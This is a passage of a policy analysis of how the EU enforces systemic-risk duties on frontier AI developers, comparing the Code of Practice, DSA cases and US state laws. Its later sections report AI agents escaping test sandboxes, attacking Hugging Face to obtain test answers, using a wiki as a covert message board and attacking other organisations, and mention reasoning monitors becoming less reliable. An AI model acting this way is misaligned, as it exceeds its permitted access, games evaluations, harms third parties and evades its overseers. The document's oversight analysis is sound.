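The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties took effect, so developers had guidance when the duties began. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with more than 1,400 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) said the Code turns the Act's high-level requirements into "concrete standards". Some commitments do this, but on the central question of how much risk is acceptable, the Code leaves each developer to set its own standard.

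The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the Code. A developer that follows it goes through these steps:

1. Write a framework. This describes how the company will assess and reduce systemic risks, who is responsible, and when it expects its models to become more dangerous than any it has now. The company must finalise the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.
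2. Identify the risks. The company looks for systemic risks of its own accord, but always has to cover four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.
3. Analyse each risk. The company tests the model, works out how harm could come about, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate may be a number or just a label such as "moderate".
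4. Decide whether the risks are acceptable. The company compares its results with risk tiers that it has set itself, and adds a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that may fail.
5. Proceed or reduce the risk. If a risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before continuing to develop, release or use the model. It may also have to restrict or withdraw a model already on the market.
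6. Report. By the time of release, the company gives the AI Office a model report justifying its decision. For its most capable models, it normally updates the report at least every six months.

The tiers must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not reached. In a template by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, one example of an unacceptable tier is the ability to carry out cyberattacks autonomously at a given level of sophistication.

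Suppose a developer sets three tiers for cyberattacks. A model reaches the first if it helps a beginner use known methods, the second if it can break into a poorly defended company by itself, and the third if it can break into a national power grid by itself. Its framework requires the developer to monitor users at the second tier and bars release at the third. Tests put a new model in the second tier, so the developer sets up the monitoring and releases the model. The AI Office can check whether the developer ran the tests, the monitoring works and the report arrived on time. The Office would find it much harder to establish that the developer should have barred release at the second tier.

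Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology sees an advantage in fixing the tiers in advance, because a company cannot then adjust its risk tolerance to suit a particular release. The protection is limited, since a developer may revise its framework between models and could loosen a tier shortly before a profitable release. But for each revision, it must explain how and why the framework changed in a dated note, which the AI Office receives.

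The Code's glossary clarifies some of the vague terms, partly by reference to industry practice. "Best practice" means what providers of these models accept as best at the time, and "state of the art" means the forefront of research and technology that goes beyond best practice. Perhaps a dozen companies are subject to the duties, so their habits could largely determine the baseline. Edelman found a similar pattern among American employers under civil rights law. Defining the terms this way can also raise the standard, because once one developer adopts a better test, the AI Office can ask the others why they have not.

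Other commitments are close to specific rules. The first report on an incident is due within a fixed number of days after the developer learns of its model's involvement:

| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters or a model copying itself out of the company's systems | 5 days |
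| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The Code also partly defines "adequate" security. A developer must at least plan for threats from insiders and from an outside group of about ten professional hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. For each relevant evaluation, the model report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that officials can form their own impression. The developer must also use independent outside evaluators or justify not doing so.

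The Code does not require the AI Office to approve a model before release. A company may submit its report on the day of release. If the company is acting in good faith and provides an interim report, the Office can let it send the full version up to 15 business days later. The Office may therefore not see the full justification until people across Europe are already using the model.

### What does signing the Code achieve?

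Under Article 55, providers may "rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. But signing the Code doesn't give a company immunity, since only a harmonised standard creates a presumption that a company complies.

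The practical benefits are as follows:

- The European Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code. They therefore know in advance what officials will examine.
- The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.
- Signatories can expect fewer requests for information, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

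Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office also treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, and did not accuse them of breaking the law.

A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties under Article 55 but must show "alternative adequate means" of complying, which the European Commission assesses. In its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission expects the company to report how it intends to comply. The Commission also stresses that the Code itself imposes no obligations, so before fining a signatory for breaking a commitment, it would presumably have to show that the signatory had also breached the Act.

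Euronews (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories, including Anthropic. Many are smaller companies that probably have no model above the threshold, in which case they have no duties under the safety chapter.

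Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Code's safety chapter and must prove by other means that it complies with the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". TechInformed noted that the first list of signatories included no company based in China, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were still missing in September 2026. The Code therefore does little to clarify what the duties mean for some of the companies whose models anyone can download and modify.

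### The Commission's powers

The Commission enforces these duties itself, through the AI Office, so it does not have to agree a draft decision with dozens of national authorities. The European Commission's online edition of the Act sets out its main powers:

- Information. Under *Article 91*, the Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and anything else it needs to assess compliance.
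- Model access. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
- Measures. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict access to a model, withdraw it or recall it.
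- Fines. Under *Article 101*, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It applies to breaches of the Act, and also to a developer that withholds information, gives misleading answers, refuses access to a model or ignores a required measure.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with €800 million for breaching a GDPR principle.

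The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted less than two weeks before the powers took effect, lets the Commission ask for a model's weights (the parameters it learned in training), access to the computers that host it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission may also make the company switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. Few data protection authorities have ever examined a company's systems as closely as these powers allow.

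Article 93 gives the Commission only a limited power to order safety improvements. It lets the Commission require compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which concern matters such as documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but it doesn't mention Article 55. The Commission can order a developer to mitigate a risk only after evaluating the model and finding a "serious and substantiated concern". If a developer's framework is plainly too weak but nobody has yet evaluated the model, the Commission can threaten a fine for breaching Article 55, but it cannot use Article 93 to order better safeguards. Article 93 doesn't expressly set the same condition for restricting or recalling a model, although any measure must be "necessary and appropriate".

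The Implementing Regulation lets the Commission order interim measures in an emergency, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and an infringement seems likely at first sight. None of Articles 91 to 93 or 101 mentions interim measures, so a developer might argue in court that the Commission had given itself a power the Act does not contain.

A developer can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission may then make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. It can reopen proceedings if the developer breaks its commitments, if the measures fail or if the risk changes significantly. Christoph compares this procedure with EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their conduct. The procedure also resembles the one that the president of Luxembourg's Administrative Tribunal suggested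 in the Amazon case.

### Fault and procedure

Article 101 allows a fine only if the developer acted "intentionally or negligently". The GDPR has the same fault requirement, which Luxembourg's regulator overlooked when it fined Amazon. The Commission knows about the requirement from the start, but may still find it difficult to meet when the duty is open-ended.

The Code may help the Commission here. If a signatory releases a model without the safeguards its own framework requires for that model's tier, it can hardly claim that it did not know what was expected. A company that followed a framework with lenient tiers has a better defence, especially if the AI Office had received the framework and not objected, so the Office has a reason to object early.

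Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. It must impose the fine within five years of the conduct, or within five years of the conduct ending if it was continuous. Each investigative step restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

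The European Commission says it still prefers to use "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, which began in 2025, and that it may use its new formal powers where the dialogues are not enough. Ireland's DPC has dealt with AI developers in much the same way. If the Commission's dialogues stay confidential, other developers will learn as little from them about what the law requires as they have from the DPC's.

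### How many people does the AI Office have?

In their July 2025 statement, the safety chapter's chairs called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the Act to grow to 200. They praised the existing staff but said there were too few, and that constant urgent deadlines left nobody responsible for following developments at the frontier. They wanted the Commission to recruit more like Britain's AI Security Institute, which approaches leading researchers directly and pays technical staff much more than is usual in government.

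Ten months later, Christoph still described the unit that oversees the most advanced models as small, and said qualified outside evaluators were even scarcer. Christoph cited a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office was also about to take on more work under the Digital Omnibus, such as supervising AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model.

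An understaffed AI Office could still check that reports arrive on time and contain the right headings. But to judge whether a developer's tests would have revealed a dangerous capability, it would need staff who could run such tests themselves, and those people can earn far more at the companies they would supervise.

### The state laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have adopted laws with a different emphasis. They mainly require large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them.

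California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must follow its framework and may not make materially false statements about its compliance. It may change the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

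New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), they must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

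These laws turn an open-ended problem into a duty that is fairly easy to check. A prosecutor in California only has to decide whether the company followed its published framework, not how safe a model should be. But a company with a vague or undemanding framework can comply without much effort. It might promise to "consider additional safeguards" once a model reaches a dangerous tier, and it would be very hard to prove that it had not considered them. An Illinois auditor who only compares a company's conduct with its framework would find broken commitments, but would not assess whether the commitments were strong enough.

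The EU's Code also lets developers set their own tiers, but Article 55 separately requires them to mitigate systemic risks. The Commission can therefore tell a company its framework is inadequate even if the company follows it perfectly. The EU's maximum fine is also far higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of revenue.

The state laws require more public disclosure than the EU Code. Under the Code, developers give their full framework and model report to the AI Office, and have to publish summaries only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. In California, journalists, researchers and employees can read a company's promises and point out when it breaks them, which may matter more to a large company than the fine.

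### Should regulators begin with principles?

In 2024, before most of these regimes existed, Schuett and colleagues argued for starting with open-ended duties. They recommended that policymakers first require developers to follow high-level principles, with specific rules for the few matters that are already well understood. They also recommended that regulators and independent third parties closely supervise how developers apply the principles, and that governments urgently build up the regulators' expertise. As knowledge improves, they argued, more of the principles should become rules.

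The argument depends on seven assumptions:

- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still at an early stage.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
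- Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-based approach may be preferable if these assumptions are wrong. The last assumption is plausible for companies the size of Google or OpenAI, but less so for a small company whose model crosses the threshold. The most doubtful assumption is that regulators are better at judging practices than at writing rules. An official needs much the same knowledge to judge whether a risk tier is too lenient as to set one, and has to apply it again for every company and every new model. A regulator without that expertise may accept whatever a developer proposes, and might do better with a few simple rules, such as the Code's deadlines for reporting incidents.

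Open-ended duties need close supervision and expert staff because developers' incentives differ from the public interest. The EU has adopted the principles and given the Commission strong supervisory powers, but staffing has lagged. Without enough staff, an open-ended duty would leave most decisions to the companies it is meant to constrain.

The AI Act provides a way to move towards rules. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and harmonised standards can eventually replace it as the main way to demonstrate compliance. But two years is a long time in frontier AI, and developers may by then have settled on practices that suit them. Christoph recommends that the AI Office ask all signatories early how they are meeting their commitments, to find any gaps before they become accepted practice.

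## What have the first attempts to enforce systemic-risk duties shown?

The European Commission enforces systemic-risk duties under two laws. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, has imposed them on the largest platforms since 2023, and the Commission has fined at least two companies under that Act. The Commission has been able to enforce the equivalent duties in Article 55 of the AI Act only since 2 August 2026. By 6 December it had sent developers formal questions but had not announced any formal proceedings, findings of breach or fines.

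### Systemic risk on online platforms

The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these companies to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and minors. Article 35 requires the companies to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce them. Independent auditors check compliance every year. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the AI Act's 3%. The Commission has to show intent or negligence to impose a fine under either law.

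Like the GDPR, the DSA combines these open-ended duties with more specific rules. For example, a very large platform must keep a searchable public archive of the advertisements it shows. The table lists the main results up to May 2026. "Preliminary findings" are accusations that the company can answer before the Commission decides.

| Date | Company | What the Commission did | Duty concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
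| August 2024 | TikTok | Made binding a promise to withdraw the TikTok Lite rewards programme | Systemic risk |
| June 2025 | AliExpress | Made several commitments binding; issued preliminary findings on illegal products | Mainly systemic risk |
| July 2025 | Temu | Issued preliminary findings on its assessment of illegal products | Systemic risk |
| October 2025 | Meta and TikTok | Issued preliminary findings on researchers' access to data and, for Meta, on how users report illegal content | More specific rules |
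| December 2025 | X | Imposed a €120 million fine | More specific rules |
| December 2025 | TikTok | Made commitments on its advertising archive binding | More specific rules |
| February 2026 | TikTok | Issued preliminary findings on addictive design | Systemic risk |
| May 2026 | Temu | Imposed a €200 million fine | Probably systemic risk |

### Does any fine rest on the systemic-risk duty itself?

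The first fine under the DSA, imposed on X, does not rest on its systemic-risk duties. The Commission found that X misled users by selling a "verified" badge without properly checking who was behind an account, kept an inadequate advertising archive and obstructed researchers who wanted public data. Each of these breaches falls under a separate article of the DSA.

When the Commission opened the case in December 2023, it also made systemic-risk allegations about illegal content and the manipulation of public debate. It decided the more specific allegations after two years, but the systemic-risk part was still open in January 2026, when the Commission extended it to X's recommendation system. Both parts concerned the same company and began on the same day, so the difference suggests the open-ended duty takes longer to enforce. But part of the delay may come from the subject, since a decision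 about public debate is more controversial than one about an archive.

The fine on Temu, an online marketplace, is a better candidate for a penalty under the systemic-risk duty. The Commission imposed it on 28 May 2026 (Eunews, 2026). In preliminary findings ten months earlier, the Commission had accused Temu of breaching Article 34 by failing to assess properly the risk that traders would sell illegal products on its site. The fine therefore probably rests at least partly on that duty.

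The evidence against Temu was fairly simple. The Commission had people shop on the site and concluded that customers were very likely to come across unlawful goods, such as unsafe baby toys. Temu's risk assessment had relied on general information about the industry, not on details of its marketplace. The Commission could show that the assessment was poor without deciding how many unsafe toys a marketplace may have.

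The TikTok Lite case also concerned a risk assessment. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded users for watching videos, without first submitting an assessment of the risk of addiction. The Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself within days, and in August it made a binding promise not to bring them back to the EU. The case took 105 days. As with accountability under the GDPR, the regulator could open a case because a document was missing, and it had leverage because TikTok wanted to expand the product.

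It is harder to prove that a company assessed a risk but did too little about it. The Commission has accused AliExpress of this over illegal products, and TikTok over features such as endless scrolling. To prove these accusations, it has to show that the existing safeguards do not work well enough, a standard that the Commission, and eventually a court, has to define.

### The Grok investigation

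The Commission first applied these duties to a generative AI system in January 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, the Commission opened a formal investigation into X over the sexualised Grok images that Ireland's data protection authority is examining under the GDPR. The Commission is investigating whether X assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's features to its service.

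The DSA covers Grok here because Grok is part of a very large platform. If a small company offered the same image generator in a separate app, Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA would not apply. Article 55 of the AI Act partly fills this gap because it applies to the developer of a powerful model, whatever product the model is in.

EU legislators have since added a specific rule. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content of people without their consent. The investigation still matters for X's earlier conduct, but a regulator dealing with the next such product can apply the ban without arguing about how carefully the company assessed the risk.

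### The incidents of summer 2026

The first test of Article 55 came from incidents that happened before the Commission could enforce it. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Five days later OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes what was known at the time. OpenAI had been testing how well two models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off some of their usual safeguards and put them in an environment without internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the test answers, apparently without any human telling them to.

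Anthropic disclosed a similar problem. Its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). On 31 July, after both disclosures, senior Commission officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026).

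Two more OpenAI incidents became public in September. On 5 September the company confirmed that its agents had used a wiki from Graz, Austria, as a message board. On 11 September independent security researchers reported that OpenAI agents had in May targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. The table shows how these events relate to the Commission's actions.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
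| May | OpenAI agents target RubyGems, according to researchers |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| By 31 July | Anthropic discloses that Claude reached three organisations |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 5 September | OpenAI confirms the wiki incident |
| 11 September | Researchers publish their account of RubyGems |
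| 18 September | A report cites the Commission as saying that OpenAI filed no formal report on RubyGems |
| 9 October | The AI Act's scientific panel holds a special meeting on loss of control |
| 14 October | News that both companies are under investigation |
| 25 November | The Commission confirms that it sent both companies requests about the incidents |
| 4 December | News that formal proceedings may open within weeks |

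### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers before the regulator, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative and says the requests show that it now expects companies to have their documents and procedures ready.

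The requests covered two subjects, one of which was safety and security. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about this. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv in an interview for *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or an AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor the use of a model after release.

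The Commission also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. Some had not published the summary of training data that the Act requires, and others had ignored earlier informal questions. The summary requirement is much easier to check than the security duties, because an official only has to look for the summary on a company's website, while the AI Office has to judge companies' answers about security.

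If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one, and then fine the company if it still does not reply. Fining a company for not answering, or for a misleading answer, may be easier than fining it for inadequate mitigation, because the Commission would only have to show that an answer was missing or wrong. The threat of such a fine also gives developers a reason to describe an incident accurately even if they doubt that the Act covers it.

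### Did OpenAI and Anthropic receive formal requests?

It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first companies to receive formal requests. Virkkunen told Euractiv in August that the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, cites a report that the requests went mainly to companies without such informal contact. In September, the Commission said it was in close contact with both OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not say whether either had received a formal request. Together, these accounts suggest the Commission may have left them out at first.

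Virkkunen's later remarks suggest otherwise. On 9 October she told the scientific panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office, that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes this speech and another in Dublin on 14 October, where she said the requests concerned "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". She did not name any company in Dublin. She had listed the same subjects in August, so both speeches probably describe the August requests, not the questions about the incidents.

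The requests about the incidents seem to have come later. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported by 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both companies after the cyberattacks. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the matter an investigation. According to Constantin's summary of that report, both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient.

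The European Commission officially confirmed the questioning on 25 November, in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked the companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the breach had affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices. The panel had contributed questions since its special meeting on 9 October, so at least some of the questioning took place after that date.

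*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a news report that describes almost the same questions and calls them a request for additional information. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Both companies had therefore received formal questions about the incidents by late November, whether or not they received the general request in August.

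The scientific panel's involvement partly makes up for the AI Office's shortage of specialists. Experts in loss of control and cyber risk can help the Office write its questions, and they may notice when an answer is evasive. But they cannot inspect a company's systems by asking questions. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself, but there is no public sign that it has done so in response to the incidents. Cornelißen reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing one model from each company in September, but does not say that this was part of an investigation.

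### Which incidents did OpenAI report?

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office but did not file a formal report on the RubyGems incident. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the lack of a RubyGems report to Euractiv in September (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). By then, the Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. It could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

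Sources disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. Euractiv reported that it had not. Cornelißen, citing Reuters, says the Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a report. Both accounts could be partly right if OpenAI filed it only just before the story became public, or afterwards. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, refused to say when the report arrived. The date matters because Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's management reportedly knew about the wiki weeks before confirming it publicly.

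Regnier said incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to state precisely what measures the company planned to take. On 11 September he said it was "high time" for the companies to get their advanced models under control, and noted that the Commission could restrict or even recall a model. A few days later, OpenAI announced a new internal framework for reporting incidents faster and disclosed further cases in which its models had taken unexpected actions. The announcement followed both the researchers' revelations and the Commission's warnings, so either could have prompted it.

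Outsiders discovered the RubyGems incident about four months after it happened. An authority that relies on companies to report incidents cannot easily tell whether they are reporting all of them. The AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on these models, which may help. An October request that covered every breach of containment, not only "serious" ones, would also remove the uncertainty about what to report for the companies that received it.

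### What makes an incident "serious"?

The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. An incident or malfunction of an AI system has to lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

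A model's escape from a test environment is not on this list, so on a narrow reading a company doesn't have to report one that causes little damage. Using a wiki as a message board annoys its owner but is hardly serious harm to property. If OpenAI is right that its agents did nothing harmful on RubyGems, there was no serious incident there either. Even a failed attack might not count. Companies can also argue that a duty to report every unexpected action would bring the AI Office far more reports than it could read.

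The broader reading relies on the duty's purpose and on the Code of Practice, which sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. An attack on another company's servers fits that description better than anything in the Act's own list. Regulators also need to learn about dangerous behaviour before somebody dies. Arnold and Llerena argue that reporting should produce the information needed to judge an incident, and that a law defeats this purpose if the duty to report applies only once the company knows how dangerous the incident was.

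Herbosch and Bastians (2026) take a position between the two in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. They consider the Hugging Face attack reportable under the Act but warn that future incidents may not be. OpenAI's reports fit this view, since the company plainly reported the most serious incident and may have read the duty narrowly for the others. Euractiv similarly noted that the law does not make clear how serious an incident has to be to be reportable.

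More specific wording would not necessarily have solved the problem, because a precise definition can still exclude an important case if its drafters imagined a different kind of accident. Arnold and Llerena compare the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all define a "critical safety incident" in the same words. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack may not meet all of these conditions.

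### Does the Act cover internal testing?

Anthropic and OpenAI could also argue that the Act did not apply. Article 2 excludes "research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market. Both the Hugging Face attack and the Anthropic incident happened during internal tests, and lawyers who spoke to the press in October thought the exemption put both incidents outside the AI Office's jurisdiction.

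The exemption is reasonable because a developer that wants to know whether a model can carry out cyberattacks has to let it try, often with its safeguards switched off. If every accident in such a test could lead to a fine, companies might test less thoroughly and learn less about their own models. The legislator excluded "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but that phrase refers to planned trials, so a company can argue that it does not include an accidental escape.

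The Commission can rely on the text of Article 55, which requires developers to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. Listing development would be odd if nothing done before release could breach the duty. Article 55 also requires adversarial testing, most of which takes place before release. On this view, the exemption lets companies experiment freely, but they must still assess and contain the risks. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans have described the possible case as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

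The exemption covers only activity before a model reaches the market, so it may not apply equally to the two models OpenAI used in the Hugging Face test. If one of them was already available in the EU, the exemption would be hard to apply to it. OpenAI has a stronger argument for the unreleased model. The Commission might then have to base its case on OpenAI's other models, by arguing that the escape exposed weaknesses in the risk assessment or security measures for products the company already sold. It would need evidence that the same weaknesses affected those products.

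This dispute matters because companies' internal models are often more capable than their public ones and may run with fewer safeguards. If the exemption covers everything before release, Article 55 would not apply when a developer knows least about a model's behaviour. A company could also keep its most dangerous model for internal use and argue that the duties never began. If the Commission's reading prevails, the Commission will have to say how secure a test environment must be, because neither the Act nor the Code specifies this precisely.

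The duties in Article 55 already applied when the incidents happened, but the Commission could not yet enforce them, and the AI Office was still treating signatories of the Code as acting in good faith. The companies could cite both facts against a finding of negligence for what happened in May or July. A failure to report or correct the problem that continued after 2 August would be easier to punish.

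### What could happen next

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or in January. But a Commission spokesperson, quoted by Stanciuc, said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The October news reports that the companies were already under investigation therefore refer to questioning, not to formal proceedings.

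Campaigners want the Commission to go further. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote an open letter, summarised by Uuk, asking EU leaders to support every stage of enforcement, from evaluating models to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers say about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. The incidents support the request for verification, since the AI Office asked for more after the companies had volunteered documents, and learned of the RubyGems incident without a formal report from OpenAI.

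The Commission has moved at about the same speed as it did under the DSA, when it opened its first formal case, against X, less than four months after the duties began. It took two more years to issue the first fine, and it left the systemic-risk allegations undecided. If a case against OpenAI or Anthropic opened in January 2027 and took as long, it would end in early 2029. The Commission could act sooner by accepting binding commitments, as it did with TikTok Lite, but the companies might then change their practices without the Commission deciding whether Article 55 covers internal testing.

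## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI, and what would make the duties bind?

The GDPR's history helps predict how the AI Act will work only where conditions are similar. Both laws leave much to interpretation and require proof of fault. But the AI Act has a different regulator with far fewer companies to supervise, and some of the harms it addresses can happen much faster.

| Feature | Data protection | Frontier AI | Does the lesson carry over? |
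|---|---|---|---|
| Vague terms | Authorities and courts disagreed about "fair" and "necessary" | "Mitigate" and "adequate" have no case law yet | Yes |
| Fault | A court annulled Amazon's €746 million fine partly because the regulator had not examined negligence | The Commission must also show intent or negligence | Yes |
| Appeals | Ireland had collected 0.5% of its fines by April 2026 | Appeals go to the EU courts and do not automatically suspend payment | Partly |
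| Companies' own documents | Authorities found missing records easier to punish than weak practices | Developers design the tests, run them and report the results | Yes, more strongly |
| Staffing | Small authorities, many complaints | A small team, but few companies | Partly |
| Enforcers | Dozens of authorities | The Commission alone | No |
| Supervised companies | Millions | Perhaps 5 to 15 | No |
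| Access | Mainly documents and inspections | Models, source code and weights | No, if the Commission uses its powers |
| Harm | Often builds up over years | May be sudden or irreversible | No, and late fines prevent less |

### What probably carries over

Disputes over vague terms could be worse under the AI Act than under the GDPR. *Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking* (Wolff, Lehr and Yoo, 2024) compared the GDPR with a draft of the Act. It argued that a data protection authority only has to show that a developer trained a model on personal data without a lawful basis, whereas it was "much less clear" what would prove a failure to mitigate risk. Showing that a developer had no lawful basis now looks harder than the paper suggested. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta's AI training because it found, on a summary assessment, that the company could rely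 on legitimate interest. The difficulty of proving a failure to mitigate risk still applies to Article 55, although a regulator can now at least check whether a signatory of the Code of Practice followed its own framework.

Regulators will also depend heavily on companies' own documents. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, a document describing the model's tests and safeguards. Astra is trained to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal during a test doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. OpenAI made the cautious choice and counted refusals as completed tasks. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails at 30 and refuses 40. By OpenAI's method it scores 70%, but a developer that counted refusals as failures would report 30% for the same answers. The two scores could put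 the model in different risk tiers, and an official who saw only the percentage would not know how refusals had been counted.

Such documents can help the Commission prove fault. According to Martino Lena, the same system card reported that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway and treated the model's alignment (its tendency to behave as intended) as the main safeguard. If the weakness in monitoring later contributed to a serious incident, OpenAI could hardly claim ignorance, but it could argue that it had considered the problem carefully and openly, which is some evidence against negligence. A developer that never looked for the weakness would leave no such record, so the Commission would have to treat the failure to look as negligent too.

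Appeals will probably take years. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion under competition law in 2009, and the dispute ended only in October 2024. Still, a company that appeals to the EU courts normally has to pay the fine provisionally or provide a bank guarantee, whereas in Ireland it pays nothing until a court confirms the fine.

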